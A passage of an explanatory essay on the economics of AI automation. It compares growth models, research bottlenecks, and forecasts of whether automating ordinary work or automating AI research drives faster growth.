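In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about half a per cent,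 the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

In the slower simulation, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything. If that is right, nobody can tell from growth statistics in the next few decades whether any human work is permanently safe from automation.

The historical estimates are shaky, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. They used ChatGPT to estimate when businesses had automated each task on a long list, and they call this measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as those estimates imply, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

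In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the difference between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to disagreement about bottlenecks. The two groups may also have different tasks in mind. The cost of a given cognitive task is falling much faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, but the cost of caring for a patient with dementia has not fallen in the same way. An economy that needs both kinds of work could grow at a fairly ordinary rate even with extremely capable AI.

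### Broad automation or automated research?

Erdil and Barnett argued in the Epoch AI essay that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work, not from speeding up science, which leaders of AI companies often describe as its greatest benefit. American output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only 0.4 percentage points, about a fifth, to research and development. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. By their estimate, a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same percentage increase in research.

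A fifth is probably too low an estimate of research's share of growth, because firms buy more equipment partly because research improves it. In the basic growth model that Aghion and colleagues start from, dividing productivity growth by labour's share of income accounts for this effect. With a labour share of 0.6, the contribution of research rises from 0.4 to about 0.67 percentage points, or 35 per cent of the total. That is still less than half, so Erdil and Barnett's main point holds.

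Their argument is stronger for complete automation. If machines can do every task in production, including making more machines, the economy can keep growing without new ideas. Suppose machines produce 40 per cent of their own value each year, 5 per cent of them wear out, and their owners reinvest half of the output. The economy then grows by 15 per cent a year (0.5 × 40 − 5) until it runs short of a resource such as land or minerals. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed several strands of this research, conclude that fully automating production would sharply raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

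This makes the last few per cent of production even more important. Automating every task can bring lasting growth even if people make all the discoveries, while automating 95 per cent of tasks brings a one-off gain.

Erdil and Barnett also doubted that automated AI research would keep accelerating itself for long. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and unlimited artificial researchers would have to share a limited number of chips. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can substitute equipment for labour. If chips can substitute for researchers just as easily, and each accounts for half the cost of AI research, making the researchers free and unlimited would speed up progress only about fivefold. But nobody has a good estimate of how easily chips can substitute for researchers, and the result is very sensitive to it.

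*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), reaches a more dramatic result by including connections between industries. Better software speeds up research in other fields, and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The result is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's argument about chips, because in this model the rest of the economy also grows and can supply more chips.

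The remaining disagreement is about which work AI takes over first. Erdil and Barnett thought AI would automate most ordinary jobs before research. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involved work such as handling samples, using equipment and directing studies. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research could be an exception. Its researchers are expensive, few regulations protect their jobs, and AI companies already know the work well. Researchers also don't have to be reliable every time, as surgeons do, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

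In November 2026, Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could make many years' worth of progress with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data.

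Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he had expected AGI to take another three decades, so his forecast is now about 15 years earlier. He still expects a long period in which AI can do much of the work but not all of it, which is when bottlenecks matter most.

### Now that AI does some of the research

AI already proves theorems and runs some computational experiments, so the case in which only people do research is out of date. The reasoning about bottlenecks still applies to the research people do. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

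Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development, which allows a rough comparison with the model. If that meant 26 per cent of tasks had become free and unlimited, the model with *r* at −1 would predict research 1.35 times as fast with researchers keeping their old tasks, and 1.8 times as fast with them moving to the remaining ones. METR found a twofold speed-up at the company, which is close to the second figure, but the match is partly luck because METR's finding covers only well-defined tasks. Still, a doubling is about what one would expect from automating a modest share of the work, and it is far from an explosion in research speed.

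Erdil and Barnett's prediction that AI would replace office workers before researchers looks less convincing than it did. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it had replaced many office workers, and only a few months before the proof, AI systems were still failing most freelance projects. But the prediction was about replacing researchers completely, which hasn't happened. In an October 2026 article on whether AI could automate AI research, Epoch AI answered, "Not yet".

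A famous theorem also does little for economic growth until somebody uses it to make something. Suppose a hypothetical drug takes three years of thinking and laboratory work and seven years of trials. If AI made the first stage instant, the drug would arrive after seven years instead of ten. A company could develop more drugs at once, but only if it could also run more trials. Charles Jones (2026) argues more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks, which delays the large gains.

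How long faster growth lasts therefore depends on whether the human part of research keeps shrinking. If it stopped shrinking at a tenth of research, because people still had to choose the problems and wait for the trials, research could become 10 to 100 times as productive with *r* at −1. With *b* at 3, the economy's productivity would eventually be about two to five times as high as it would have been without AI. Growth would then return to a rate set by the number of human researchers, however good the machines became at the other nine tenths.
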